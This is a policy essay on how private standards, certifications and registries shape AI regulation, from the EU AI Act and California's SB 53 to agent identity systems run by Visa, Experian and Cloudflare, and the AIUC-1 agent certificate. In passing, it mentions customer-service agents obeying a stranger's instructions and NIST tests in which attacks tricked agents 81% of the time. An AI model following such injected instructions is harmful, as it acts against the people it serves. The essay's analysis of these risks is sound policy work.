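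NIST's free framework carries a political risk. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. Texas law refers to the most recent version of NIST's guidance, so a federal agency can change what protects a company in Texas without a vote of the Texas legislature. A president can't order changes to ISO's standard, but most of the experts on ISO's committees work for companies that will use it.

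Neither document sets a demanding test. ISO/IEC 42001 tells a company to choose objectives such as fairness, assess its impacts and keep records, all measured against the company's own policy. Hadfield and Clark call this the "technical deficit" because the details that matter stay with the company. China's standard for generative AI is more specific. It requires a model to refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. Precise standards have their own problems, because China's regulations also require AI services to uphold "core socialist values".

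### The European route

The EU's AI Act of 2024 goes further than any of the state laws in relying on private standards. High-risk systems, such as software for hiring or policing, must be accurate, robust and open to human oversight, but the Act doesn't define how accurate or how open. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply that detail:

1. The Commission sends a request to the European standards bodies. It made the AI request in May 2023, covering ten subjects from risk management to cybersecurity.
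2. A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, called JTC 21, drafts the standards. More than 1,000 experts take part, but only national standards bodies vote on them.
3. The Commission assesses each standard and, if it reflects the Act, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.
4. A company that follows a cited standard gets the presumption of conformity, but only for the requirements that the standard covers.

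A company may prove compliance without following the standard, but it then has to make the whole case itself. Most companies will prefer to use it. Since the toy-safety judgment, people can at least request the standard's text from the Commission.

The committee missed its August 2025 deadline. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC suspended their usual consensus process for the six most delayed drafts and gave them to a small group to finish. The Commission proposed postponing parts of the Act to 2027 and 2028 because of the delay, according to Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*. This dependence, which has little to do with price, means that slow drafting by a private committee can hold up a public law. Companies that want more time then benefit whether or not they caused the delay.

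Until the standards arrive, each company decides for itself what compliance means. Just Security gives the example of an agency that uses AI to look for benefit fraud when no standard sets an acceptable rate of false accusations. The agency or its supplier sets its own rate in writing, and when the system wrongly accuses people, a court will look at that document first. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud with the help of a risk-scoring algorithm, and no outside benchmark forced it to stop. A published limit might not have stopped it either, but it would have given outsiders something to compare its record with.

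### What the Commission can still control

In *European standardization in flux*, Hennessy and Mügge examine how the EU steers standards bodies it doesn't own. They drew on more than fifty documents and ten interviews. The interviews were off the record, so parts of their account are hard for others to check.

The Commission's strongest control comes at the last step, because a standard gives no presumption of conformity if the Commission refuses to cite it. Outside consultants usually assess standards for the Commission, but it has said that it will assess the AI standards itself. EU governments and the European Parliament can also object to a standard. The EU pays part of the standards bodies' costs too, and ETSI's income from this source fell from just over €3 million in 2021 to just under €1.5 million in 2023, for reasons that are not public. If the bodies fail to deliver, Article 41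 of the Act allows the Commission to write "common specifications" instead, an alternative that GSA lacked with DUNS.

The Commission formally can't interfere with a standard's content once the standards bodies have accepted its request. In practice, its officials have followed the discussions far more closely than usual, and by some accounts have objected when drafts departed from the Act.

ISO/IEC 42001 covers a company's processes and deals mainly with risk to the organisation, whereas the EU AI Act covers products and deals with risk to people's health, safety and rights. Members of JTC 21 judged the standard insufficient for these reasons, and work began on adapting it. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may therefore have a good defence in Texas but no presumption of conformity in Europe.

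National bodies in the US and Europe objected to the October 2025 fast track, and Hennessy and Mügge warn that such interference could damage the legitimacy of European standards. They could not establish whether the Commission had pressed for the fast track. The objection is fair on procedure, but the alternative was to keep waiting for rules needed to protect people's rights.

### Company safety frameworks that became legal duties

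The largest AI developers had begun writing their own rules before any law required them. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Each described tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards that would follow if a model had them. Each company could change its framework whenever it liked. Under its 2025 version, OpenAI could adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones.

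California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million a year. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* puts the cost of that much computing at roughly $100 million in 2023, so small companies are unlikely to meet either threshold. For those above them, the law takes over the companies' practice and adds to it:

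| | Before SB 53 | Under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a framework | Voluntary | Required |
| Following it | A promise | Required |
| Changing it | At will | Allowed, but the company must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days |
| Outside standards | Optional | Optional, but the company must disclose whether and how far it uses them |
| Serious safety incidents | The company chose whom to tell | Report to the state within 15 days |
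| Breach | Bad publicity | Up to $1 million per violation |

The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, but it sets no minimum level of safety, and developers still choose their own tests and thresholds. Because the state can fine developers for breaking their commitments, they have a reason to promise less. A fine can be at most 0.2% of a covered developer's yearly revenue, so publicity and the risk of lawsuits probably matter more.

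New York's RAISE Act, which AI Law Tracker lists as applying from 1 January 2027, similarly requires developers to disclose how they handle outside standards. The Illinois law adds a yearly audit by an independent third party, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. An auditor can establish whether a developer did what it promised, but a developer that made weak promises could pass the audit with an unsafe model.

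The problem for the public with frameworks like these is that the regulated company writes the test, and legislators who are used to seeing these documents may go on treating them as sufficient. The frameworks don't create the kind of lock-in that DUNS did, since each company writes its own and nobody can charge a rival for using it. The thresholds also don't fit Stigler's account of firms that use regulation to keep out newcomers, because a newcomer has no duties until it is very large.

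### Licensed private regulators

SB 53 leaves developers to decide what counts as safe and to check whether their own models qualify. Hadfield and Clark's licensing scheme would give both jobs to others. They use the example of a model that could help terrorists make biological weapons. A government would license companies to test models for this danger, and every developer of the most advanced models would have to hire one by a set date. A panel of experts would grant licences only to testers whose work justified high confidence in a model, and would withdraw them if standards slipped. Testers would compete to find better methods. Hadfield and Clark claim that government control of the goal would fix industry's dominance of standards committees.

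One objection to letting developers choose their own regulators is that they will choose lenient ones, just as bond issuers wanted generous rating agencies. Hadfield and Clark answer that licensed regulators would compete only on cost and efficiency, because all of them would have to reach the same outcome. Rivals would have a reason to expose a regulator that cheated, and officials could watch five or ten regulators more easily than a thousand AI companies. Hadfield and Clark attribute the failures of the rating agencies, and of the safety oversight of Boeing's 737 MAX, to governments that didn't supervise the companies they relied on.

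Hadfield and Clark's answer is convincing where officials can count the outcome. A regulator of self-driving cars that goes easy on its clients will soon have more crashes on its record. Nobody can count bioweapon attacks that a model might one day assist, so a lenient tester would look the same as a strict one until something went badly wrong. The tests are uncertain too. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that measure what assessors want to measure. Hadfield and Clark also concede that two or three developers of a given kind of AI could not support a competitive market of regulators, and the most advanced models come from nearly that few developers.

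States have adopted parts of Hadfield and Clark's model. In September 2026 California set criteria for designating independent verification organisations, under a bill that the non-profit Fathom sponsored. Telecompaper's *Californian law-makers back voluntary AI safety framework with third-party checks* describes the scheme as voluntary. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), a companion law orders a state registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and will bar anyone not on it from auditing compliance with state law. OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed them, arguing that a California-only regime would add to fragmentation. Virginia has ordered a study of licensing. Hadfield and Clark's model would need both licensed auditors and a duty to hire them in the same jurisdiction, but California doesn't require developers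 to hire its approved auditors for safety checks, and Illinois requires developers to hire an auditor without having a licensing scheme.

The Transparency Coalition expects reputation to keep auditors honest and points to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving Enron's books. But the agencies that rated Enron survived, because financial rules still required their ratings. Reputation will keep AI auditors honest only if developers can replace a discredited one.

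### The case for private bodies without a mandate

Mueller and Yoo (2025) argue in *Taking Standards Seriously* that private standards, though far from ideal, work better than regulation does in practice. Governments have a poor record of choosing technology. In the 1990s, US officials promoted the Clipper Chip, an encryption device with a built-in key for the police, but abandoned it within a few years, after a researcher found serious flaws. Voluntary standards, by contrast, have to win users. Many people expected Bluetooth to become the usual way to connect devices to a local network, but Wi-Fi did instead because it was faster and had a longer range.

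Competition could instead produce weak standards, because the companies that adopt them also bear the cost. Mueller and Yoo reply that governments can threaten to regulate, that existing law on discrimination and negligence still applies, and that a company choosing the weaker of two standards would face a public backlash. The second reply is the best, because victims can sue without waiting for a regulator. A backlash would require the public to compare the standards, but shoppers took little notice of a green bar in their browser, and few will compare two technical documents about bias.

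The argument also depends on standards staying voluntary. Once a law gives a defence or a presumption to companies that follow a particular standard, they have a reason to choose it even if a better one exists. Laws that accept any recognised equivalent preserve more competition between standards, provided somebody is willing to recognise new ones.

A self-regulatory organisation goes further than a standards body by making rules for its members and punishing those who break them. FINRA, which American brokerage firms fund, can fine or expel a broker. The SEC approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. AI developers could set up a similar body that, for example, requires members to complete certain tests before releasing a model.

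Antitrust law limits how far AI developers could go in regulating themselves without a government behind them, since competitors who agree to hold back a product may be restraining trade. Good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. In 2015 it ruled against North Carolina's dental board, which practising dentists controlled and which had driven cheaper teeth-whitening businesses out of the market. The board was a state agency, but it had no immunity because the state had not actively supervised it. Developers could probably share test methods safely. A binding rule to delay releases would need oversight from an agency with real power, like the SEC's over FINRA, and that agency would need the expertise that self-regulation was supposed to make unnecessary.

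### Who sits on the committees

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in January 2025 that 55% of the 143 JTC 21 members it had identified worked for companies or consultancies. Civil society groups allege that large technology companies have co-opted the process, and the European Ombudsman opened an inquiry in September 2025. The Commission complained in 2022 that some multinationals had more votes in ETSI than the bodies representing whole groups of stakeholders. The EU then let only national standards bodies vote on the standards it requests. International committees are harder to enter, and some at ISO and its partner, the International Electrotechnical Commission, refused to let European groups representing trade unions and small businesses take part.

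These figures show who had the chance to influence the standards. Carpenter and Moss's test also depends on whether the industry used that chance and whether the public lost by it. The US Supreme Court case *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) is an example of stronger evidence. Makers of steel electrical conduit, the piping that protects wires in buildings, recruited 230 people to join a private fire-safety association and vote against allowing plastic conduit in its electrical code. The proposal to allow it failed by 394 votes to 390. Many states and cities routinely adopted that code as law, so the vote kept a rival product out of buildings across the country. The Court held that the steel companies could be liable under antitrust law.

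Nobody has produced similar evidence about JTC 21. Its members rejected the ISO definition of risk, which would have suited companies already holding an ISO certificate, and this counts a little against capture. But companies can afford to send staff to years of meetings, and Just Security notes that industry participants have a reason to keep specifications loose. Capture through vague standards would be harder to detect than a rigged vote. The best way to look for it is to check whether the finished standards contain limits that a company could fail to meet.

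## Identity and reputation systems that companies have built for AI agents

Most standards that AI laws cite deal with how a company develops or manages an AI system. They don't help an online shop decide whether to serve an AI agent that visits its website. Payment networks, a credit bureau and several smaller companies now offer ways to make that decision, without waiting for a law to require them.

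An online shop receives any automated visit as a series of requests for web pages, so an agent comparing headphones for a customer can look the same as a scraper copying the price list or a bot trying out stolen card numbers. The shop loses sales if it blocks all of them and is exposed to fraud if it lets them all in. Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* (2025), the notes accompanying its sample code, adds that the shop must establish whether an agent is acting for a real customer and whether that customer told it to buy.

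Older ways of recognising bots work badly for AI agents. A program usually sends a name with each request, but anyone can copy that name. Internet addresses are harder to fake, but cloud companies rent them to many customers, so an address may not show who is using it. An agent could agree a password with a few shops, but not with every shop on the internet. The draft standard *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) lists these drawbacks.

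It is hard to tell how common shopping agents are. When Visa (2025) launched its protocol, it cited an Adobe figure that AI-driven traffic to US retail sites had grown by 4,700% in a year. That figure is based on the share of visits that AI tools generate, which would include people who click a link in a chatbot's answer. Visa's *From bot to buyer* reports a more relevant figure, a 25% rise in malicious bot transactions over six months (40% in the US), but it covers bots of every kind, and Visa is promoting a remedy for the problem.

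### One purchase, step by step

Peters (2026), in *Experian Agent Trust*, describes a customer who asks an agent to find noise-cancelling headphones for a trip. If the shop used every layer now on offer, the purchase would go like this:

1. Before any shopping, the agent's developer creates a pair of keys, as a website's operator does when applying for a certificate. The developer registers the agent and its public key with Visa or Mastercard, which keep separate directories.
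2. The customer gives the agent a mandate, which sets the approved shops, a spending limit and other conditions. ACI Worldwide, a payments software company, explains that the customer can then issue a payment token that works only within the mandate, so the agent doesn't need the real card details.
3. The agent asks the shop for the headphones page and signs the request with its private key. The signature covers the shop's address and the page. It comes with an expiry time, a one-time code, and a tag showing whether the agent is browsing or paying.
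4. Cloudflare, whose network sits between many websites and their visitors, checks the request before it reaches the shop. As Lohe and Allen, in *Securing agentic commerce*, describe it, Cloudflare fetches the public key from the directory, confirms that the request is in date and the one-time code is new, and then verifies the tag and the signature.
5. At checkout, the agent can pass on details that show whether the customer already has an account, along with payment data in the form the shop prefers.
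6. Experian issues a token confirming that a verified person, that person's device and the agent belong together, with a real-time estimate of fraud risk. Its registry also scores the agent on its past behaviour.
7. The shop accepts or refuses the order.

A shop can use some of these layers and ignore the rest. Only the method of signing requests comes from an open standards group.

### What the signature proves

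The signing method is called Web Bot Auth. Each request includes a web address where the agent publishes its public keys, and the website fetches the keys to check the signature. The web address serves as the agent's identity, so sites still recognize the agent after its operator replaces a key.

A valid signature proves only that somebody holding a key from that address signed the request. Meunier and Major, who work for Cloudflare and Google, state that a website cannot learn from it who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. An operator can also abandon one address and set up another, and the protocol doesn't try to prevent this.

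In the basic version, the signature has to cover only the website's name, so anyone who intercepts it can also reuse it on any page of that site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend a lifetime of no more than 24 hours. Visa and Mastercard largely prevent reuse by requiring the one-time code, and Visa also ties each signature to a particular page. No one has yet solved the problem of stolen private keys. The draft defines no way to revoke a key, so the agent's operator has to take the public key down and wait for each website to refresh its copy.

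The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, set up a working group for Web Bot Auth in October 2025. Its charter, published on the IETF page *Web Bot Auth*, directs the group to take care to avoid "architectural bottlenecks" and excludes identifying end users, defining a vocabulary for bots' intentions, and assigning reputations to bots from its work. Companies have supplied all three privately. Visa and Mastercard defined tags for browsing and paying, while Experian provides the link to the user and the reputation score.

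The working group was due to submit its main specifications by April 2026, but it adopted its first draft of the protocol only on 1 September (IETF, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, 2026). Companies had already built on earlier versions. The group has since changed the format of one field, but the new draft lets websites accept the old format because existing agents still send it. Early users' choices are therefore already constraining the standard slightly.

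Some engineers would prefer that websites not identify agents. In *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, Rescorla and Barnes (2026) propose a system that lets a site admit the bots it wants, and limit how often they visit, without tying a request to a specific sender. That would be better for privacy, but a site could not use it to build a record of each agent's conduct. Meunier and Major want agents to identify themselves, but they warn that a key belonging to one person could let websites track that person. Experian creates what it calls a "persistent link" between a person, a device and an agent, so at least Experian could follow someone's purchases from shop to shop.

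### What the payment networks added

Visa announced its Trusted Agent Protocol, developed with Cloudflare, in October 2025. According to VentureBeat, a shop, or a company like Cloudflare acting for it, checks the signature on each agent's request against Visa's registry of approved agents. The signature shows which agent sent the request. The first version applies only to Visa's network. Mastercard's equivalent is Agent Pay, and American Express also plans to use Web Bot Auth.

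A developer who wants an agent to work with any card will probably have to register with several card networks. The extra work should be small, because the networks share a signing method. Shops have even less to do if Cloudflare checks the agents for them.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) standardises how an agent starts and completes a payment, while Visa's protocol deals with who the agent is before any money moves (Payment Expert, 2025). OpenAI and Stripe have another protocol for checkout, which Visa says its own will complement. In the AP2 specification, Google warns that without a common protocol, retailers and payment companies will build closed systems, and customers' preferred agents will work only in some shops. Google has its own protocol to promote, but Visa and Mastercard already keep separate directories, which is a mild form of this fragmentation.

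A directory's power depends on how shops treat agents that aren't in it. Lohe and Allen wrote that Cloudflare would offer its customers a rule that lets every agent registered with Visa or Mastercard past their other bot protection. Each site's owner would choose whether to turn it on. If many owners did so while blocking most other automated traffic, an unregistered agent would struggle to shop anywhere, and agents would in practice have to register, even without a law requiring it. Browser makers gained control over certificate authorities in much the same way.

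Cloudflare would have several roles in this arrangement. One of its engineers co-wrote the signing standard, it checks signatures for shops, and it plans to connect its toolkit for building agents to Visa's and Mastercard's protocols. Google is in a similar position with certificates. There is no evidence in the record that Cloudflare favours agents built with its own tools. Because the signing method is open, a shop that suspected favouritism could check signatures itself or hire another network to do it.

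### Experian's registry and other lists of agents

Experian (2026) announced Agent Trust on 30 April with Visa, Cloudflare and the start-up Skyfire as collaborators. Skyfire's protocol, KYAPay, gives agents a standard way to declare who they are, which platform they run on and whom they represent. Akamai, a competitor of Cloudflare, joined in May, according to FinTech Global's *Experian adds Akamai to AI agent trust ecosystem* (2026).

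| Layer | Who provides it | Open or closed |
|---|---|---|
| Signing method (Web Bot Auth) | IETF working group | Open draft standard |
| Check in front of the website | Cloudflare, other networks or the shop | Private services using an open method |
| Approval of agents for card payments | Visa, Mastercard | Published protocols, private directories |
| Format for an agent's details (KYAPay) | Skyfire and partners | Open format |
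| Link to a person, and the score | Experian | Closed |

Experian describes its scoring as "dynamic" and based on "behavior and other risk signals". The announcement contains no formula, no price and no procedure for operators to contest a score. Experian also calls the service "platform-agnostic", meaning shops can use it alongside different payment systems. An operator's score could still be worth nothing outside Experian's registry.

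*AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026) proposes an open format in which an agent carries a trust score alongside its identity. Hood submitted the draft for a single company, Nomotic, so it doesn't have the backing of an IETF group. A common format would let shops read scores from several registries, but each registry would still decide how to calculate them.

Other registries mainly help people find or manage agents. Microsoft's lists the agents running inside a customer's organisation so that the customer's IT staff can control them. GoDaddy, which sells domain names, has a naming service that ties an agent to a domain and a certificate. The NANDA index, a research project that began at MIT, would keep only a short entry for each agent, pointing to a signed description stored elsewhere. An agent name based on a domain is fairly easy to take elsewhere, because the owner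 can move the domain to another registrar without changing it, but no similar arrangement exists for records of an agent's conduct.

### What the licences cover

The owner of a standard can charge for its text, for patent licences or for conformance testing. Anyone can read the text of agent protocols such as the Web Bot Auth draft and Visa's specification for free. The reference code for Web Bot Auth is under the Apache 2.0 licence, according to the blog post *web-bot-auth*. That licence lets anyone copy, change and sell the code, and it includes a patent licence from the code's contributors.

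The patent licence applies to the code, so a company that writes its own version from the specification can't safely rely on it. The IETF requires participants to disclose patents they know of that cover their contributions, but not to promise to license them on FRAND or any other terms. The lack of a licence will matter only if somebody turns out to hold such a patent, as Unocal did with California's gasoline rules.

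Visa's licensing position is less clear. It has published its protocol and sample code, but a catalogue of software projects lists the code's licence as "other" instead of naming a standard open-source licence. Anyone planning to build a business on the code would need to read Visa's terms first.

In 2025 Google transferred control of Agent2Agent, a protocol agents use to pass tasks to each other, to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that manages open-source projects. Anthropic did the same later that year with the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to outside tools. These transfers make it hard for the companies to tighten the protocols' terms later.

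An open-source licence does not entitle an agent to a place in Visa's directory or a good score in Experian's registry. The companies that run these lists can also charge for each check, even if the protocol is free. theCUBE Research's *The Agent Economy Is Building Itself a Credit Bureau* asserts that registries will charge per query, but Experian has not announced a price. If Experian did charge per query, a regulator that required its score without capping the fee would be doing what Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac did with FICO scores.

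### The AIUC-1 certificate and its insurance

Signatures and registries deal with agents that arrive from outside. A company choosing an agent for its own customer service worries instead that the agent will leak data, invent a refund policy or obey a stranger's instructions. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched a certificate for AI agents, AIUC-1, for these buyers in 2025.

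*What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, by the cybersecurity executive Zeltser, describes a certification with more than 50 controls in six areas, including security and reliability. AIUC tests the agent itself every quarter with attacks modelled on real failures, and an outside auditor reviews the company's controls once a year. By contrast, a company could hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate without anyone having tested its agents with attacks.

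Schellman became the first accredited auditor in February 2026 (Schellman, 2026). It collects evidence and writes the report, while AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate. The same month, the voice-software company ElevenLabs announced the first insurance policy based on the certificate, after its agents had gone through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. The policy covers risks such as an agent giving a customer wrong information. ElevenLabs did not disclose how many tests its agents failed or the policy's coverage limit.

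Zeltser objects that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the seller decides which product to certify and which of its tools and data to include. The seller also picks the auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business. His more serious objection is that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance. He compares this with issuer-paid credit ratings.

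AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, because they would lose money if certified agents caused damage. The rating agencies had no such incentive, since they did not pay when a bond defaulted. Whether AIUC's incentive is strong enough depends on the sums involved. In a hypothetical case, a company pays AIUC $100,000 a year, and overlooking a weakness raises the chance of a $2 million claim by one percentage point. The extra expected loss is $20,000, so AIUC would do better to pass the agent than to lose the customer. The added risk would have to exceed five percentage points before AIUC lost money by passing the agent. If other insurers cover part of the loss, AIUC's incentive is weaker.

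Larger claims would change the result. Neely (2026), in *AIUC $40m*, repeats the start-up's premise that a $20 coding agent can do $200 million of damage. One percentage point of that is $2 million, far more than the fee. But the incentive is that large only if the policy pays out the full $200 million, and insurers usually set limits well below the worst case. Neely thinks insurance will discipline companies faster than government frameworks do, because it turns trust into "a contract with exclusions". Those exclusions also limit which losses the insurer has a reason to prevent.

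In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit, let companies display an AIUC-1 mark on its public registry of cloud and AI providers. The Alliance contributes to the standard, so its recognition isn't an independent endorsement. The British standards body BSI has also started offering the AIUC-1 certificate (*AIUC Agentic AI Certification*), and the audit firm Sensiba has provisional accreditation.

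A buyer who dislikes AIUC-1 can still ignore it, because the certificate doesn't yet carry the kind of legal benefit that made ratings valuable to issuers. A rival may also appear. Insurance Journal's *Harbor Emerges From Stealth with $10M Funding to Handle AI-Agent Risk* (2026) reports on one new start-up in this business, though AIUC has raised four times as much. If a regulator accepted only AIUC-1, AIUC would have the guaranteed demand that rating agencies had, and it would keep more jobs in-house than any of them did.

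### How much use these systems get

The companies' announcements don't give the number of registered agents, checked requests or completed purchases. Experian notes that Cloudflare protects about 20% of the world's internet traffic, which indicates how many websites could check agents, not how many do. Experian's existing products account for the $15 billion to $19 billion in fraud losses it helps clients avoid each year. Visa's launch announcement names a dozen companies, including Shopify and Stripe, that gave feedback on the protocol.

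ElevenLabs has more than three million voice agents on its platform, but that total doesn't show how many are certified or insured. The company describes one customer that certified an agent in four weeks. AIUC's group of security advisers grew from more than 60 in February to more than 250, according to a later count by Sensiba, though advisers may never buy a certificate.

The evidence supports the claim that large companies have built these systems and connected them to one another. It doesn't yet show that agents or shops depend on any of them, which would be necessary for lock-in.

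### Is it a credit bureau?

theCUBE Research argues that Experian and others are rebuilding the credit bureau for agents, without the legal protections that took decades to add. The article ends by offering a certification record as part of the solution, so its author has something to sell. The comparison can still be checked point by point.

| | Credit bureau | Experian's agent registry |
|---|---|---|
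| Whom the file covers | A person | An agent linked to a person |
| Source of the record | Lenders' reports | "Behavior and other risk signals" |
| Scoring formula | Secret | Unpublished |
| Way to dispute an error | Required by law | None announced |
| Do customers have to use it? | Mortgage lenders do | Shops can choose |

Reputation scores for AI agents closely resemble consumer credit scores when it comes to secrecy and disputes. Congress wrote the Fair Credit Reporting Act for consumers, and it is unclear whether the Act covers a score attached to software that acts for one identifiable person.

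The article is less convincing when it compares the registry to a bureau that scores people on behaviour they never agreed to have observed. Experian's token is supposed to signal the customer's consent, and Visa passes on a shopper's identifiers only with permission. But consent may become a formality if an agent won't work without it, as it has with most terms of service.

An agent's record could tie its owner to one company more than a credit file does. Most large lenders report to all three bureaus, so a borrower has a history with each, but an agent's good record with Experian may exist nowhere else. theCUBE Research adds that a registry can control whether an agent's request gets through, because networks check the registry before the request reaches the shop's own software. The shop still chooses the rule that the network applies, but it may never find out about the good customers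 it turned away.

The comparison with credit files breaks down because an agent's record may not describe a single, stable entity. A person can't easily become someone else, so a lender can use past repayments to help predict future ones. An agent's developer can replace the model inside it overnight, and the new version may behave differently under the old score. Thousands of customers may also use copies of the same agent. If the copies share a score, one customer's fraud lowers it for all the others, but if each copy has its own, most will have too short a history to judge.

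An operator with a bad record can also start again under a new identity. Suppose registering costs $100 and shops keep a new agent under tight limits for 30 days, which costs its operator $200 a day in lost business. An operator caught cheating can start again for $6,100, so any fraud that brings in more than that is profitable. If shops treated new agents like established ones, starting again would cost only $100 and the reputation score would deter almost nobody.

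A reputation system for agents therefore has to treat newcomers badly, whether they are honest or not. Small developers will find this hardest to afford. People new to borrowing have a similar problem with Classic FICO. The waiting period also creates a switching cost. An operator moving to a rival registry would lose its record and face the same $6,100 cost, so at a 5% discount rate it would pay up to about $305 more a year to stay. Operators could avoid this by registering with several companies from the start.

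Linking each agent to a verified person, as Experian does, makes it harder to escape a bad record by replacing the agent, because the owner stays the same. But a thief can use a real person's identity, which is how many unauthorised workers got through E-Verify. The device check should make that harder. The link also moves the record from the software to its owner. The better Experian tracks owners who replace their agents, the more its registry becomes a file on people, and the stronger the case for giving them the rights that borrowers have.

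theCUBE Research would prefer signed credentials that travel with the agent and that shops can check without contacting a registry. That works well for permissions, since an agent has every reason to show proof that its owner authorised a purchase. It works badly for conduct, because nobody carries around a credential recording their own fraud. Someone else has to hold the complaints. The article's other proposal, a public log of every decision to downgrade an agent, suits conduct records better, because an operator could find the decision and challenge it, and other registries could read it too.

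## Government rules and proposals for identifying AI agents

American law does not yet require anyone to register an AI agent or keep a public record of its conduct. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, notes that AI companies register as ordinary businesses and medical device makers register products that may contain AI, but the US has no registration system for AI itself. China registers algorithms and chatbots.

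Some binding rules cover disclosure. The EU's AI Act requires providers to design chatbots and similar systems so that people know they are dealing with a machine. A California law from 2018 bars using a hidden bot to mislead people into a purchase or a vote. Neither law requires a company to say whose machine it is. Governments have otherwise approached agents mainly through standards and guidance.

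### What NIST has published

NIST does much of the federal work, and Texas law already rewards the use of its AI risk framework. On 17 February 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative. IDMWORKS, a consultancy, describes it as the first US government programme devoted to the security and interoperability of agents. The programme helps industry write standards, encourages open-source protocols and supports research into how agents prove their identity, but it imposes no new duties.

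IDMWORKS explains the urgency by citing NIST research from January 2025, in which new methods of attacking agents succeeded 81% of the time. Identity checks would help victims find out whose agent was involved, but they would not stop every such attack, since an agent that an attacker has tricked still signs its requests with a valid key.

Another part of NIST, the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, released a draft on 5 February. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (NIST, 2026) proposed a project to show how existing identity standards could work for agents. NIST asked companies what information an agent's identity must include, which standards would need changing and which products they already had. The draft drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026).

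Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* explains that the NIST project is not aimed at outside agents from untrusted sources, though NIST may add them later. A bank could use the results to control its own agents, but an online shop would learn little about a stranger's agent. While NIST works on agents that organizations run themselves, Visa, Mastercard and Experian are offering shops ways to identify outside agents.

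NIST gave its reasoning in August in a blog post, NIST's *Back to the Future*. Many people give an agent their own password, which means that the records show the person acting and nobody can prove otherwise. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier and credentials, tied to whoever operates it. With the protocols NIST discusses, an office worker's travel booking could go like this:

1. The employer gives the agent an identifier and records who operates it.
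2. When the worker asks for a flight, the employer's system issues a token for that job alone. It works only on the travel site, only up to $800 and only for an hour.
3. The system ties the token to a private key that the agent holds, so a thief who copies the token can't use it.
4. The travel site checks the token and records that the agent acted for the worker.
5. If the agent passes part of the job to another agent, the second one receives no more authority than the first had. Engineers are still developing the specification for this step.

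Many developers give an agent a permanent key that lets anyone who finds it access an entire service. Asking the worker to approve each of the agent's actions would not be much safer. NIST warns that people who see too many requests start clicking "allow" without reading, as they do when an attacker floods them with login prompts.

These methods suit an employer, which controls both the agent and the system that issues the tokens. NIST acknowledges that consumer agents are harder to identify, because a business may not be able to tell an agent from a customer if both use the same password. The industry group FIDO is developing credentials that would tie an agent to its user, but the work is at an early stage.

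A second post in the series, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed on 27 October with principles for building such systems. Like the August post, it is non-binding advice on a government blog.

A closed registry run by a single vendor could follow good security advice. It could give each agent a unique identifier, tie it to an operator and issue short-lived tokens with narrow permissions, as NIST recommended in August. It could also use the open protocols NIST favours, such as OAuth 2.0, which lets people connect one app to another without sharing a password. Open protocols make it easier to replace the software that issues tokens, but the vendor could still keep each agent's history private. To exclude such a registry, a rule would have to require something besides good security, such as letting operators take their records with them when they leave,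 or letting shops check an agent's identity without the vendor's permission.

### China and Singapore

China has moved towards a single system for identifying AI agents. On 26 June 2026 its State Administration for Market Regulation released a standard called "Artificial Intelligence Agent Interconnection". *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) reports that the standard has seven parts, ranging from the overall architecture to identity codes and the tools that agents use. State television described a unified identity framework for all AI agents and said companies could plug in standard components, which would make agents cheaper and faster to develop.

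China issues both compulsory and recommended national standards. Cao calls the new standard a guideline, which suggests it is recommended, although a Chinese law can make it binding by citing it.

A government standard can give private companies power over everyone who follows it. The ITU's video standard was a public document, but nobody could follow it without using Motorola's patents. In China's case, the important question is who may issue the identity codes. If several organisations can issue them in a common format, operators will be able to switch issuers, as websites switch certificate authorities. A single issuer would be in Dun & Bradstreet's position, although a public one would have less reason to raise the price.

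Singapore's framework for governing agents, issued in January 2026, is voluntary guidance.

### How a private registry could become compulsory

The clearest precedent is NIST's cybersecurity framework, which federal purchasing made a condition of doing business. In an early 2026 blog post, TinyFish predicts that NIST's definitions for agents will also become purchasing requirements. So far, nothing NIST has published requires anyone to use a private agent registry.

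Government agencies have a need that a vendor could fill. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that Doug Cossa, a senior US intelligence official, said in August that the government had no unified way to establish the identity of AI agents across agencies. The government was in a similar position in the 1990s, when it gave up its own contractor code because DUNS already worked. If only one company's agent registry is ready when agencies start buying, officials could choose it for the same sensible reason.

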